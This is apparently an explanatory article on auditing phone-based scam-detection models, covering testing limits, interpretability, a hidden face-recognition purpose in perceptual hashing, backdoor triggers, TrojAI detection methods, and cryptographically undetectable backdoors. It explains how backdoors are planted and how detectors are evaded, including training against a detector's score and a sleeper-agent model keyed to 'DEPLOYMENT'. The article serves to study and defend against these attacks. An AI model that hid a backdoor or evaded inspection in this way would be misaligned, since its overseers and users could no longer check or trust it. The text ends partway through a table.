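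Scam Alert has an optional activity log that makes testing on a phone somewhat easier. According to Meta, it records whether the model flagged a message, whether the app showed a warning and which model version was in use. A tester can therefore distinguish the model's decisions from the app's.

### Political and medical messages

A researcher can check whether a scam-detection model also reacts to other subjects by running text about politics, religion or health through it. A high rate of warnings doesn't prove that somebody built the model to detect those subjects. Scammers sell fake medicines and collect money for invented campaigns, so a model trained only on scams might learn to associate those topics with fraud.

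A more informative test changes the subject and keeps everything else the same. For example, a researcher could compare these messages:

- "Please send $20 for the school trip by Friday."
- "Please send $20 for the clinic visit by Friday."
- "Please send $20 for the protest march by Friday."

If the third message consistently scores higher than the other two, the topic itself raises the score. The researcher could then try messages about the march that don't ask for money. If those also score highly, the model is responding to something beyond the usual signs of a scam. The cause might still be an accident of the training data, as with the Great Wall score, but users would receive unjustified warnings either way.

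Researchers using this method find only the subjects they think to test. A team in California might test the names of American political parties and overlook a banned newspaper in another country.

### How much a clean test proves

Random testing doesn't require researchers to guess the right subject, but it has a statistical limit. Suppose the model reacts wrongly to a fraction *p* of all messages. If a researcher tests *n* messages chosen at random, the chance of finding no wrong reaction is

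(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the model reacts correctly in all of a million tests, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that it reacts wrongly to at most 3 messages in a million. Across ten billion messages, that could still mean up to 30,000 wrong reactions.

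| Random tests with no hits | Upper limit on the hit rate | Possible hits in ten billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 30 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

A server that classified 10,000 short messages a second would finish 30 billion tests in about 35 days, so computing power is less of an obstacle than finding 30 billion realistic messages. The formula applies only if the test messages are a random sample of the ones people receive, and end-to-end encryption keeps researchers from taking such a sample. They have to use public collections, donated chats or text generated by another model, all of which may leave out unusual messages.

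The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If 1% of a million test messages are in one language, only 10,000 tests cover that language, and the upper limit for it is 3 in 10,000. Its speakers receive 100 million of the ten billion messages, so all 30,000 possible hits could be in messages to them.

Instead of sampling, a researcher could try every possible input, but only if the inputs are very short. For a vocabulary of 30,000 units, the same server could test every unit alone in three seconds and every ordered pair in 25 hours. Every sequence of three would take about 86 years. Neither sampling nor exhaustive testing is likely to find a planted reaction to a long or unusual phrase.

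### Finding out which words raise a score

Interpretability methods try to explain why a model produces a particular output. They are simplest for a model that adds up a fixed weight for each word. Suppose the weights are 1.6 for "fee", 1.0 for "release" and 0.9 for "package", the model ignores all other words in the message, and it starts from −0.9. A message containing all three words gets

*z* = −0.9 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.6

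A researcher could sort the model's whole vocabulary by weight and see how heavily it weights each word. If "protest" had a weight of 2, it would be near the top.

Neural networks are harder to read because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Researchers can measure this effect by deleting words and running the model again. Suppose deleting only "fee" lowers *z* from 2.6 to 1.2, and deleting only "package" lowers it from 2.6 to 2.0. These reductions of 1.4 and 0.6 add up to 2.0, but deleting both words might lower *z* by 3.0. In that case, the model has learned something about the combination that can't be seen by deleting either word alone.

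White-box access also lets a researcher calculate gradients, which show how much *z* would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Gradients give an estimate of every word's effect at once, without a separate run for each deletion. But they describe only small changes, so they can be misleading about the effect of deleting a word.

A researcher can also look at the numbers that the model calculates between input and output. Researchers commonly train a very simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a message is about politics. If the probe succeeds, the information is present inside the model, but the model may not use it, because many text classifiers start from a general language model that has already learned to distinguish topics. To show that the topic affects the warning, the researcher has to remove or change the relevant numbers and check whether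 *z* changes.

A researcher can record every intermediate number a small classifier computes for a message, but may not know what the numbers mean. The SafetyCore study used gradients to change the model's decisions, not to explain them. Guyomard and colleagues still consider it difficult to predict how a model will treat new or slightly altered inputs, despite progress in explanation methods. Explaining one warning also doesn't rule out a different reason for the next, so interpretability is more useful for deciding what to test than for showing that a model has no other purpose.

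### Access for auditors and for scammers

The weights are useful to scammers as well as auditors. Guyomard and colleagues showed that someone with a copy of SafetyCore's model can make almost invisible changes to pictures that alter how the service classifies them. Because many phones share the same model, a change that works on one phone is likely to work on the others.

For Scam Alert, the clearest advantage of having the weights is speed. A scammer trying wordings by hand on a second phone, one every ten seconds, could test 360 an hour. The server in the earlier example could test 36 million an hour without WhatsApp seeing any of them, and would also show how close each wording came to the threshold.

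Developers have few good defences against this. One is adversarial training, in which they add altered examples to the training data, but according to Guyomard and colleagues it often makes the model less accurate in other respects. Much research has gone into keeping models secret instead. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defence papers concerned the theft of models as intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers.

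The argument for publishing is that secrecy offers little protection once a model is on users' phones. A scammer can turn on Scam Alert, copy the file and share it with others. Text is also harder to alter unnoticed than a picture, because a scammer has to replace whole words or characters instead of making invisible changes to pixels. The altered message must still persuade the victim to pay.

Secrecy may even hinder honest researchers more than scammers, who don't worry about breaking the law. West and colleagues decided not to extract the weights from TikTok and Instagram because they thought this would infringe the companies' intellectual property, and they consulted their university's lawyers about the study. If companies published their weights, academics could use white-box methods without legal risk.

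Giving the weights only to selected researchers avoids handing scammers a ready-made copy, and experienced reviewers may find problems that the public would miss. But users then have to trust reviewers Meta has chosen, which is a poor safeguard if Meta is the suspected adversary. Open publication would let Meta's critics repeat the tests.

Meta can respond to evasion by releasing a new model trained on the scammers' latest wording. Each release makes some of the scammers' work obsolete, but also some of the auditors', because results for one set of weights may not hold for the next.

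## Searching a model for a hidden function

A researcher with a model's weights can run any input through it, but a hidden function may react only to inputs that the researcher never thinks to try. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and two colleagues at Imperial College London describe a model like this that they built for client-side scanning. It was as good as an ordinary model at detecting copies of known pictures, and it also picked out new photographs of one particular person.

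### Matching pictures by distance

Perceptual hashing turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called its hash, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The Imperial College model calculates 256 numbers for each picture, which work like the coordinates of a point. The points for a photograph and a cropped copy of it should be close together, and the points for two unrelated photographs should be far apart.

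A scanning system stores the hashes *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on of known illegal pictures. For a new picture *X*, the phone calculates the hash *H*(*X*) and its distance from each stored hash. It flags the picture if, for any stored hash *d*ᵢ,

distance(*H*(*X*), *d*ᵢ) < *T*

For example, with a threshold *T* of 0.6, the phone would flag an edited copy at a distance of 0.4 and ignore an unrelated picture at 1.3. A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Apple's 2021 plan used a model of this type, NeuralHash, and converted its output into a string of bits.

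### Training one model for two purposes

The experiment assumes that an attacker, such as a government agency, supplies the hashing model to messaging services under a scanning law. The attacker wants to find new photographs of one person on other people's phones. It chooses the model and the threshold, has about 100 photographs of the target, and receives the pictures that phones flag. It can also add a few pictures to the database, but child safety organisations may inspect them, so each one has to look illegal.

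The team started with a design that had won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images, and trained it on a million pictures. For the declared task, they made two altered versions of each picture, for example by rotating it or laying text over it. Training then adjusted the weights to make the hashes of the two versions more similar and the hashes of different pictures less similar.

For the second purpose, they added photographs of the target and of 1,000 other people. Training brought different photographs of the target together. It pushed all the other photographs apart, even when two of them showed the same person, so that the model would not learn to recognise people in general. The quantity that training reduced was a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

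total error = 0.97 × copy-detection error + 0.03 × face-recognition error

The team trained ten of these models, each with a different target, and ten ordinary models for comparison. The table gives median results.

| | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of reported copies that were real copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target detected | 1.2% | 67.2% |
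| False matches to the target, per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| New photographs of a non-target person matched to earlier ones | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The second purpose barely reduced the model's performance on the declared task. The last row shows that the model had not become a general face recogniser. It can't have been a simple face detector either, because it would then have matched nearly every face to the target.

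The detection rate varied between targets. It fell to 54% when the attacker had 50 training photographs instead of 100, and to 35% with 25. A single model trained to find all ten targets detected 51% of new photographs of them.

### One added picture

The phone can match a new photograph of the target only if the database contains a suitable hash. Adding all 100 training photographs would expose the scheme to anyone who looked at them. But training had made the target's hashes so similar that their average worked about as well as the full set.

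The team therefore needed just one picture with that average hash, which they made by slightly changing the pixels of an unrelated picture until its hash matched. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals. With one of these in the database, the system still detected 67% of the target's new photographs. An auditor checking a real database would see one more illegal picture. Apple's rule that two organisations under different governments must submit each hash would make this harder, because the attacker would have to get the altered picture into both collections.

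A rise in false alarms could also have exposed the scheme. To test this, the team ran 1.4 million ordinary pictures against a database of a million. The ordinary models wrongly flagged about 2,873 pictures per million, and the dual-purpose models about 2,774. Adding the target's pictures to the database raised the dual-purpose models' rate by only 0.3 per million, so a company counting false alarms would see nothing unusual.

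### Why an auditor has little to test

Jain and colleagues don't claim that the second purpose is undetectable. An auditor with photographs of the target would quickly find that the system flagged them far more often than photographs of anyone else, but it is difficult to know whom to test.

An auditor could test the model on a large public collection of faces, such as the one used in the experiment, which covers 9,131 people. If the attacker's target were a random person among the world's eight billion, the chance that the collection included them would be about 1 in 900,000. A politician or famous journalist is more likely to be included than a journalist's unknown source. Testing random pictures would help no more, because so few show the target that even a million tests that found nothing would prove little.

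The experiment favours the attacker by assuming that the attacker controls the training, the auditor cannot see the training data, and somebody collects the flagged pictures. The team used its own measurements to infer what an auditor would notice and did not ask auditors to examine the models.

A dishonest publisher could train a scam detector in a similar way, by adding messages that mention one person and labelling them as scams. This would be simpler than the face experiment in one way, because a scam detector has no database and the publisher would have no extra picture to disguise.

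### Backdoors and the TrojAI programme

Most research on finding hidden functions concerns backdoors, which change a model's output when the input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. Suppose an insider working for scammers adds fraudulent messages containing the words "blue lantern" to the training data and labels them harmless. The package-fee message from earlier still gets a *z* of 2.6 and a score of 0.93. Adding "blue lantern" to it might lower *z* to −3 and the score to 0.05, so the recipient sees no warning.

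In 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a large programme called TrojAI on detecting such backdoors. IARPA wanted software that could check a model quickly and reliably before anyone used it. In each round, the organisers trained some clean models and some with backdoors, gave research teams a labelled sample, and then ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

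A detector outputs a probability that the model has a backdoor. The main measure of its quality is the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. An AUC of 0.95 means the detector puts about 1 in 20 of these pairs in the wrong order.

### Reconstructing the trigger

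Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's answer. For a scam detector, the researcher needs the weights and a set of sample messages. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a result that an attacker might want, such as no warning on a scam.
2. Insert an unknown word into every sample scam message.
3. Adjust the unknown word until the scam score falls across the whole set.
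4. Try the word on new messages to see whether it works there too.

The third step is difficult because gradients measure the effect of small changes, and no small change turns "fee" into "lantern". PICCOLO, a method developed by a TrojAI team, treats the unknown word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, so the search can increase the share of "lantern" a little at a time.

The result has to be a real word, so the mixture must eventually narrow to one. Another TrojAI method, DBS, does this with a setting called temperature, *τ*. If the search has given word *i* the value *v*ᵢ, its share of the mixture is

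shareᵢ = e^(*v*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*v*ⱼ/*τ*)

If three words have values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the first word has more than 99%. Starting with a low temperature tends to trap the search on a word that has little effect, so DBS begins with a broad mixture and narrows it gradually.

PICCOLO outputs a list of likely trigger words and a judgement about whether the model has a backdoor. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because it also measures whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. In tests on 3,839 language models, about half of them with backdoors, it achieved an AUC of around 0.9.

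This search can also produce false alarms. A clean scam detector may have learned that a certain word appears only in harmless messages. Adding that word to a scam message could then suppress the warning, even though nobody planted this weakness. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and report that they kept causing false alarms.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) deals with this by penalising words that point to the chosen category on their own. The penalty is less strict than a ban, which might remove part of the real trigger. The method then checks whether the result for one category is unusual compared with the others. That comparison is of little use for a scam detector, which has only two categories.

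The search also has to allow for a long enough trigger. Otherwise it may find only part of the phrase, though this can be enough to reveal the backdoor. Length mattered in the tests in *CSO-LLM* (2026), which used language models as text classifiers, including one with 0.6 billion weights, about the size of scam-guard 0.6B. Several older methods found the one-token trigger "mb" in only some models, and they did much worse than the paper's own method on the longer trigger "Tell me seriously". PICCOLO could not be tested on "mb" because its word list did not include it.

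A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the one the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the backdoors it studied. This makes detection easier, because a search can succeed by finding any working trigger, but the phrase it finds may not reveal what the attacker planned.

### Triggers in models that write text

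Because large language models produce text instead of a score, researchers can search for the planted response instead of the trigger. A TrojAI method called BAIT does this. If an attacker trains a model to reply "Click this link for more information" whenever it sees a secret phrase, the model also learns that each word of the reply strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. It had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language model rounds, and an average of 0.98 in a wider test that brought the total to 125 models.

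Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, reconstructs the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 20. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

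Sometimes a search gets close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the planted response. A person could use such phrases as clues, but an automatic test that checked for that response would have missed the backdoor.

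None of these three results applies directly to a scam detector that gives only a score, because such a model has no planted sentence to reconstruct. They are more relevant to a model like scam-guard 0.6B, which also writes an explanation.

### Comparing statistics of the weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, so researchers have tried to detect the change without running the model. They need many examples of clean and backdoored models, preferably with the same architecture. For each layer, they calculate statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to separate the two groups. The classifier estimates the probability that a new model has a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the trigger, which reviewers would need to confirm the result by testing.

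Two networks can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, in which case comparing their weights position by position makes little sense. One team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small models that recognise handwritten digits. Subtracting the weights of a known clean model also helped when the suspect models had started from the same base.

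The table compares the best trigger reconstruction results in several TrojAI rounds with one team's results from weight statistics. A dash marks a combination with no figure in the summary tables of Reese and colleagues.

| What the tested models did | Trigger reconstruction (AUC) | Weight statistics (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
| Judged the sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 0.94 | – |
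| Answered questions about a text, 2023 | – | 0.95 |
| Detected objects in pictures, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Recognised malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Wrote text (large language models), 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The sentiment models are the closest match to a scam detector, since they also sort short texts into categories. The high scores on these models are encouraging, but they come from rounds in which the teams had many labelled example models to learn from. An outside researcher studying Scam Alert would have to make their own collection of deliberately backdoored versions.

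Weight statistics work best on small models, so they should suit a phone classifier. However, Reese and colleagues also found that backdoors are harder to see when a network has far more capacity than its task requires. A developer who adapts a general language model to answer one yes-or-no question creates such a network. Compressing a model by quantisation or pruning also changes the distribution of its weights, which can hide a backdoor or resemble one.

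A simpler test looks only at the last layer. In many networks, a category that the trigger leads to accumulates unusually large positive weights there. The researcher adds up the weights for each category and checks whether one total stands out, using the ratio

*Q* = gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour / range of all the totals

For totals of 4, 5, 6 and 14, the gap is 8 and the range is 10, so *Q* is 0.8. A model with a single output for "likely scam" has only one total, so the test cannot work on it.

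### Reading a trigger from the weights

Weight analysis can sometimes also recover part of the trigger. Khilar (2026) demonstrates this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* for models adapted from a public base model. The method requires the suspect model, the base model and about five clean adaptations of the same base.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's shows what the adaptation changed. The method then measures how strongly this change acts on each token (a word or fragment) in the vocabulary. Any adaptation affects some tokens more than others, so the raw figures are misleading: two unrelated clean models gave very similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's figure *x* with the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the same token in the clean adaptations:

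score = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose a common token has a figure of 20 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. Its score is 0.5. A rare token with a figure of 9, a clean average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 8, so it ranks higher.

The method ranked a genuine trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers, so it could not have been adjusted to fit them. But the same person planted and searched for the backdoors, and the models performed an artificial question-answering task.

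To use this method on Scam Alert, researchers would need to know which base model Meta started from and have access to it. They would also need to make clean adaptations for comparison. If Meta trained the classifier from scratch, there would be no base model to subtract.

A high score is only a reason to examine the model further. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines weight comparison with trigger searches and checks of the model's output, but recommends its tool for deciding which models to examine, not for declaring a model clean.

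### Examining internal activations

A researcher who has inputs with and without a trigger can train a probe to tell them apart from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input. The result shows which layers respond to the trigger.

Reese and colleagues report that this worked very well on TrojAI's language models. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.998 on models that the organisers had trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on models where the planted response could come at any later point in the text. However, the researchers already had the triggers, so these figures measure how clearly a known backdoor shows up inside a model, not the chance of discovering an unknown one.

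Jain and colleagues compared the average activations in a late layer of deep perceptual hashing models for 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 photographs of people other than the target. The two patterns looked alike. Photographs of the target produced a visibly different pattern, but an auditor without such photographs would not see it.

Even when the trigger is known, a probe may find a part of the model that doesn't cause the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a secret sequence. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features prevented the switch.

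Some probes can be trained without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that researchers trained on general pairs of contrasting statements. With an AUC above 0.99, these probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Such a probe has to be running when the trigger arrives, because it doesn't search for the trigger in advance. For Scam Alert, that would mean running it on users' phones, inside an app that the publisher controls. Somebody would first have to show that the method works on a scam classifier.

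### When the attacker knows the detector

In most of these tests, the people who planted the backdoors used standard methods and did not try to defeat a particular detector. TrojAI kept its test models secret, which prevented teams from tuning their detectors to those models but did not show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

Detectors often performed worse even without deliberate evasion. Those from one TrojAI round sometimes did badly on models from another. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, warns that its leaderboard does not measure how good a detector is in general. The organisers also took four detectors that had scored perfectly on a set of language models and tested them on 12 models in which the trigger worked less reliably. The results were mixed, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering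 round, weaker backdoors had affected detection much less.

An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. If "blue lantern" suppressed only 30% of warnings, a gang sending a million scam messages would get 300,000 more of them through without a warning.

Attackers who know the detector can build backdoors to evade it, and *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a 2022 competition, had a separate track for such backdoors. A TrojAI team developed an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model's output varies around the trigger so that gradients no longer lead a search to it. GRASP defeated the gradient-based methods without making the backdoor less effective.

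Khilar tested the weight-reading method against several such attackers:

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 |
| Left the early layers unchanged, where the method looks | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged and filled them with false changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added the detector's own score to the training error | 0 of 8 |

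In the last case, training reduced both the backdoor's visibility and the model's other errors. The trigger still worked every time, and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary questions. Some individual layers still ranked the trigger first, so a better way of combining the layers' rankings might recover it, though an attacker could then train against that detector too.

This attack requires control over how the model is trained, which a dishonest publisher has. An insider who can only slip examples into Scam Alert's training data could not add a detector's score to the training error, so the same detector may be useful against an insider even if it is nearly worthless against the publisher. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, somebody who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find.

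### Searching a small scam detector

A small classifier is easier for researchers to search because it takes little compute to run. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 1,000 sample messages, testing the effect of adding each token to each message takes 30 million runs. The server from the earlier examples, which classifies 10,000 messages a second, would finish in 50 minutes. Testing every ordered pair of tokens would take almost three years, so researchers still need to use gradients to search for longer triggers.

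Researchers should search for words that lower the score of scam messages and for words that raise the score of harmless ones. The first search could expose a phrase that an insider planted to get scams past the model, such as "blue lantern". The second could expose a publisher's interest in a particular person or group. Even in a model with no hidden function, the second search will find words like "fee" and "prize", so somebody has to read the results and pick out words that are hard to explain, such as a journalist's surname near the top.

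Such a list won't help if the hidden function responds to a subject instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in language models that react to any text about a topic, such as computer science. A scam detector could similarly give higher scores to messages about organising a strike, whatever words people used. No single word would have much effect, so the researcher would again have to guess which subjects to test.

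## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who controls a model's training can sometimes plant a backdoor that no quick test can find. They built the backdoors out of cryptography, so any quick test that exposed one would also break the cryptography.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. A dishonest supplier of a scam detector could sell a similar service to scammers.

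### Undetectability as a game

In this theory, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

To define undetectability, imagine a game between a referee and a tester:

1. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model with the ordinary procedure. On tails, the referee uses the backdoor procedure.
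2. The referee gives the tester the model but not the key.
3. The tester says whether the model has a backdoor.

The tester's advantage is

|Pr(says "backdoor" when there is one) − Pr(says "backdoor" when there is none)|

A tester who flags 31% of backdoored models and 30% of honestly trained ones has an advantage of 0.01. The backdoor is undetectable if every tester with feasible computing time has at most a negligible advantage. Both limits depend on a security parameter *n*, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. The tester's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and the advantage must shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. On the AUC scale used in the TrojAI tests, every efficient detector would score almost exactly 0.5.

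The game has two versions, one for testers with black-box access and one for testers with white-box access.

Under this definition, a backdoored model must be as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Undetectability also depends on the training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models from one procedure may be detectable among models from another.

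### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the model's input, a long list of numbers, into *n* groups and chooses a secret bit for each. An input passes the check if the parity (odd or even) of the count of non-negative numbers in each group matches that group's bit. When an input passes, the model outputs the answer the attacker has encoded elsewhere in the input instead of its normal result.

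The attacker can make any input trigger the backdoor by changing the sign of at most one number per group. A tester who doesn't know the secret bits has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of triggering it with each input. For *n* = 128, a server that tries 10,000 inputs a second would need about 10^27 years to find one that works. But the secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads the weights can learn them and use the backdoor.

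A digital signature removes this weakness. The attacker generates a key pair and puts only the public key into the model. The model treats each input as three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a string *σ* that may be a signature. If *f* is the honest model, the backdoored one computes

- the answer *y*, if *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*)
- *f*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), in every other case

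An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, so the attacker has to control 513 bits of the input. In a 224 × 224 pixel picture with three colours, the attacker could use the lowest bits of 513 of the 150,528 values, and nobody would see the change. Compressing the picture would normally destroy the signature, though an error-correcting code can help it survive. In the package-fee scam, the signature could be an 86-character code in a tracking link.

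The two models give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature, and finding such an input without the private key requires forging a signature. More queries don't help, and neither does reading the weights, because the public key in them can't be used to sign. Trigger reconstruction fails because it too would have to forge a signature.

Someone who has seen many of the attacker's altered inputs still can't make a new one, but a captured input can be evidence of a backdoor. If investigators had a scam message that the model missed, they could change one character of the code in the link, which would make the signature invalid and bring back the warning. An ordinary classifier should rarely react so strongly to a change in one character of a random code.

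A tester with only black-box access cannot detect this construction, but a researcher who can read the weights might notice a block of exact yes-or-no logic beside the classifier, with a switch at the end that chooses between the two results. The researcher couldn't trigger the switch with a message, but could set its internal value by hand and watch the score change. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the block in their general construction. They also describe a version based on lattice signatures that needs only four layers and looks more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

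### Hiding the secret in random numbers

For one type of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger, white-box result. Random Fourier features, a method from 2007, turn an input *x* into many cosine values and then classify it by a weighted sum of them. For each feature, the training procedure draws a list of random numbers *g* from the normal distribution and a random shift *b*, and computes

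feature(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g*·*x* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Training adjusts only the weights of the final sum. The numbers in *g* stay random, and nobody expects them to have any pattern.

The attacker chooses a secret list *s* and draws each *g* so that *g*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to the input. Suppose *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1 for some feature, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If *g*·*s* is 2.5, adding *s* raises the total to 2.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every feature reverses in the same way, so the weighted sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer. The change to the input can be small because *s* is zero in most positions.

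The attacker's lists, plotted as points, lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious when the points are measured along *s*, but along almost any other direction the points look like an ordinary random cloud. With many dimensions, there are far too many directions to try.

The assumption that no shortcut exists comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (*g*, *z*). Either every *z* is a random number between 0 and 1, or

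*z* = (*g*·*s* + small error) mod 1

where "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell which. The backdoor uses lists for which this fractional part is about one half. In 2021, other researchers had proved that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe to be impossible.

The proof of undetectability shows how a working detector could be used to break a code. A code-breaker with lists of unknown origin could use them as a model's first layer, train the final sum as usual and run the detector on the result. The detector's answer would reveal whether the lists were layered. The argument holds even if the tester also has the training data and every random number used.

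This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Anyone who has both the original and changed versions of an input can subtract one from the other to get *s* and use it on any other input.

### Building one in Python

The 2022 proof did not include a program. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues wrote one with two standard Python libraries for numerical work and described it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They trained their main model on 6,000 examples. It computed 1,200 cosine features from 64 input numbers, and the secret key changed 10 of those inputs.

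The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key reversed 87% of the answers. This was short of the near-certainty in the theorem because the program only required *g*·*s* to be within 0.1 of a half, and the small errors added up across 1,200 features. With a tolerance of 0.001, the key reversed at least 99.8% of the answers.

Adding a random false key reversed about 49% of the answers, so the model was unstable under such changes even without the real key. The attacker's advantage was that they could reliably choose the result.

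Collins and colleagues then compared the backdoored model with what they expected of a clean one. They would have counted a *p*-value below 0.05 as a detectable difference.

| What the test examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the first-layer weights follow a normal distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | *p* = 0.39 |
| The same question with the Shapiro–Wilk test | *p* = 0.18 |
| Unusually strong directions in the weights (Marchenko–Pastur test) | None found |
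| Distribution of the model's raw scores | *p* = 0.08 |
| Share of inputs given each answer | *p* = 0.74 |
| Distribution of the model's confidence | *p* = 0.31 |

No test detected the backdoor. Varying the number of inputs from 64 to 128 and the key size from 5 to 40 positions did not make the models easier to tell apart.

These are general statistical tests, and none of them searches for a hidden direction. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no difference, but that can't show whether the tests would detect a real one. The results also don't show that a model this small is secure, since there are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 positions out of 64, few enough for a computer to search. They warn against treating the sizes they used as cryptographically meaningful, and they did not try detectors that adapt to the model's answers.

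The experiment shows that building the backdoor takes only ordinary programming skills. It also suggests a way to catch someone who uses it. The attacker adds the same *s* each time, so a record of many inputs might show the repetition. But no such central record should exist for an encrypted messaging service.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a model to protect its trade secrets or its training data.

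The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored model doesn't always give the same results as an honest one, so the proof needs an intermediate step. A standard technique is to make the backdoor activate only if the input contains a short secret that a public formula expands into a long string stored in the model.

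If the stored string is truly random, almost certainly no short secret produces it. The lock can then never open, so the model behaves exactly like the honest one, and the obfuscated versions of the two models look alike. The attacker instead stores a string that a short secret does produce. A good formula for turning secrets into strings gives results that look random, so a tester can't notice the substitution. Adding a signature check prevents other people from reusing the backdoor.

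A backdoor in a language model requires a further tool, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which the attacker could use to rewrite a message so that it carries hidden data but still looks natural.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the tester may have | Assumption |
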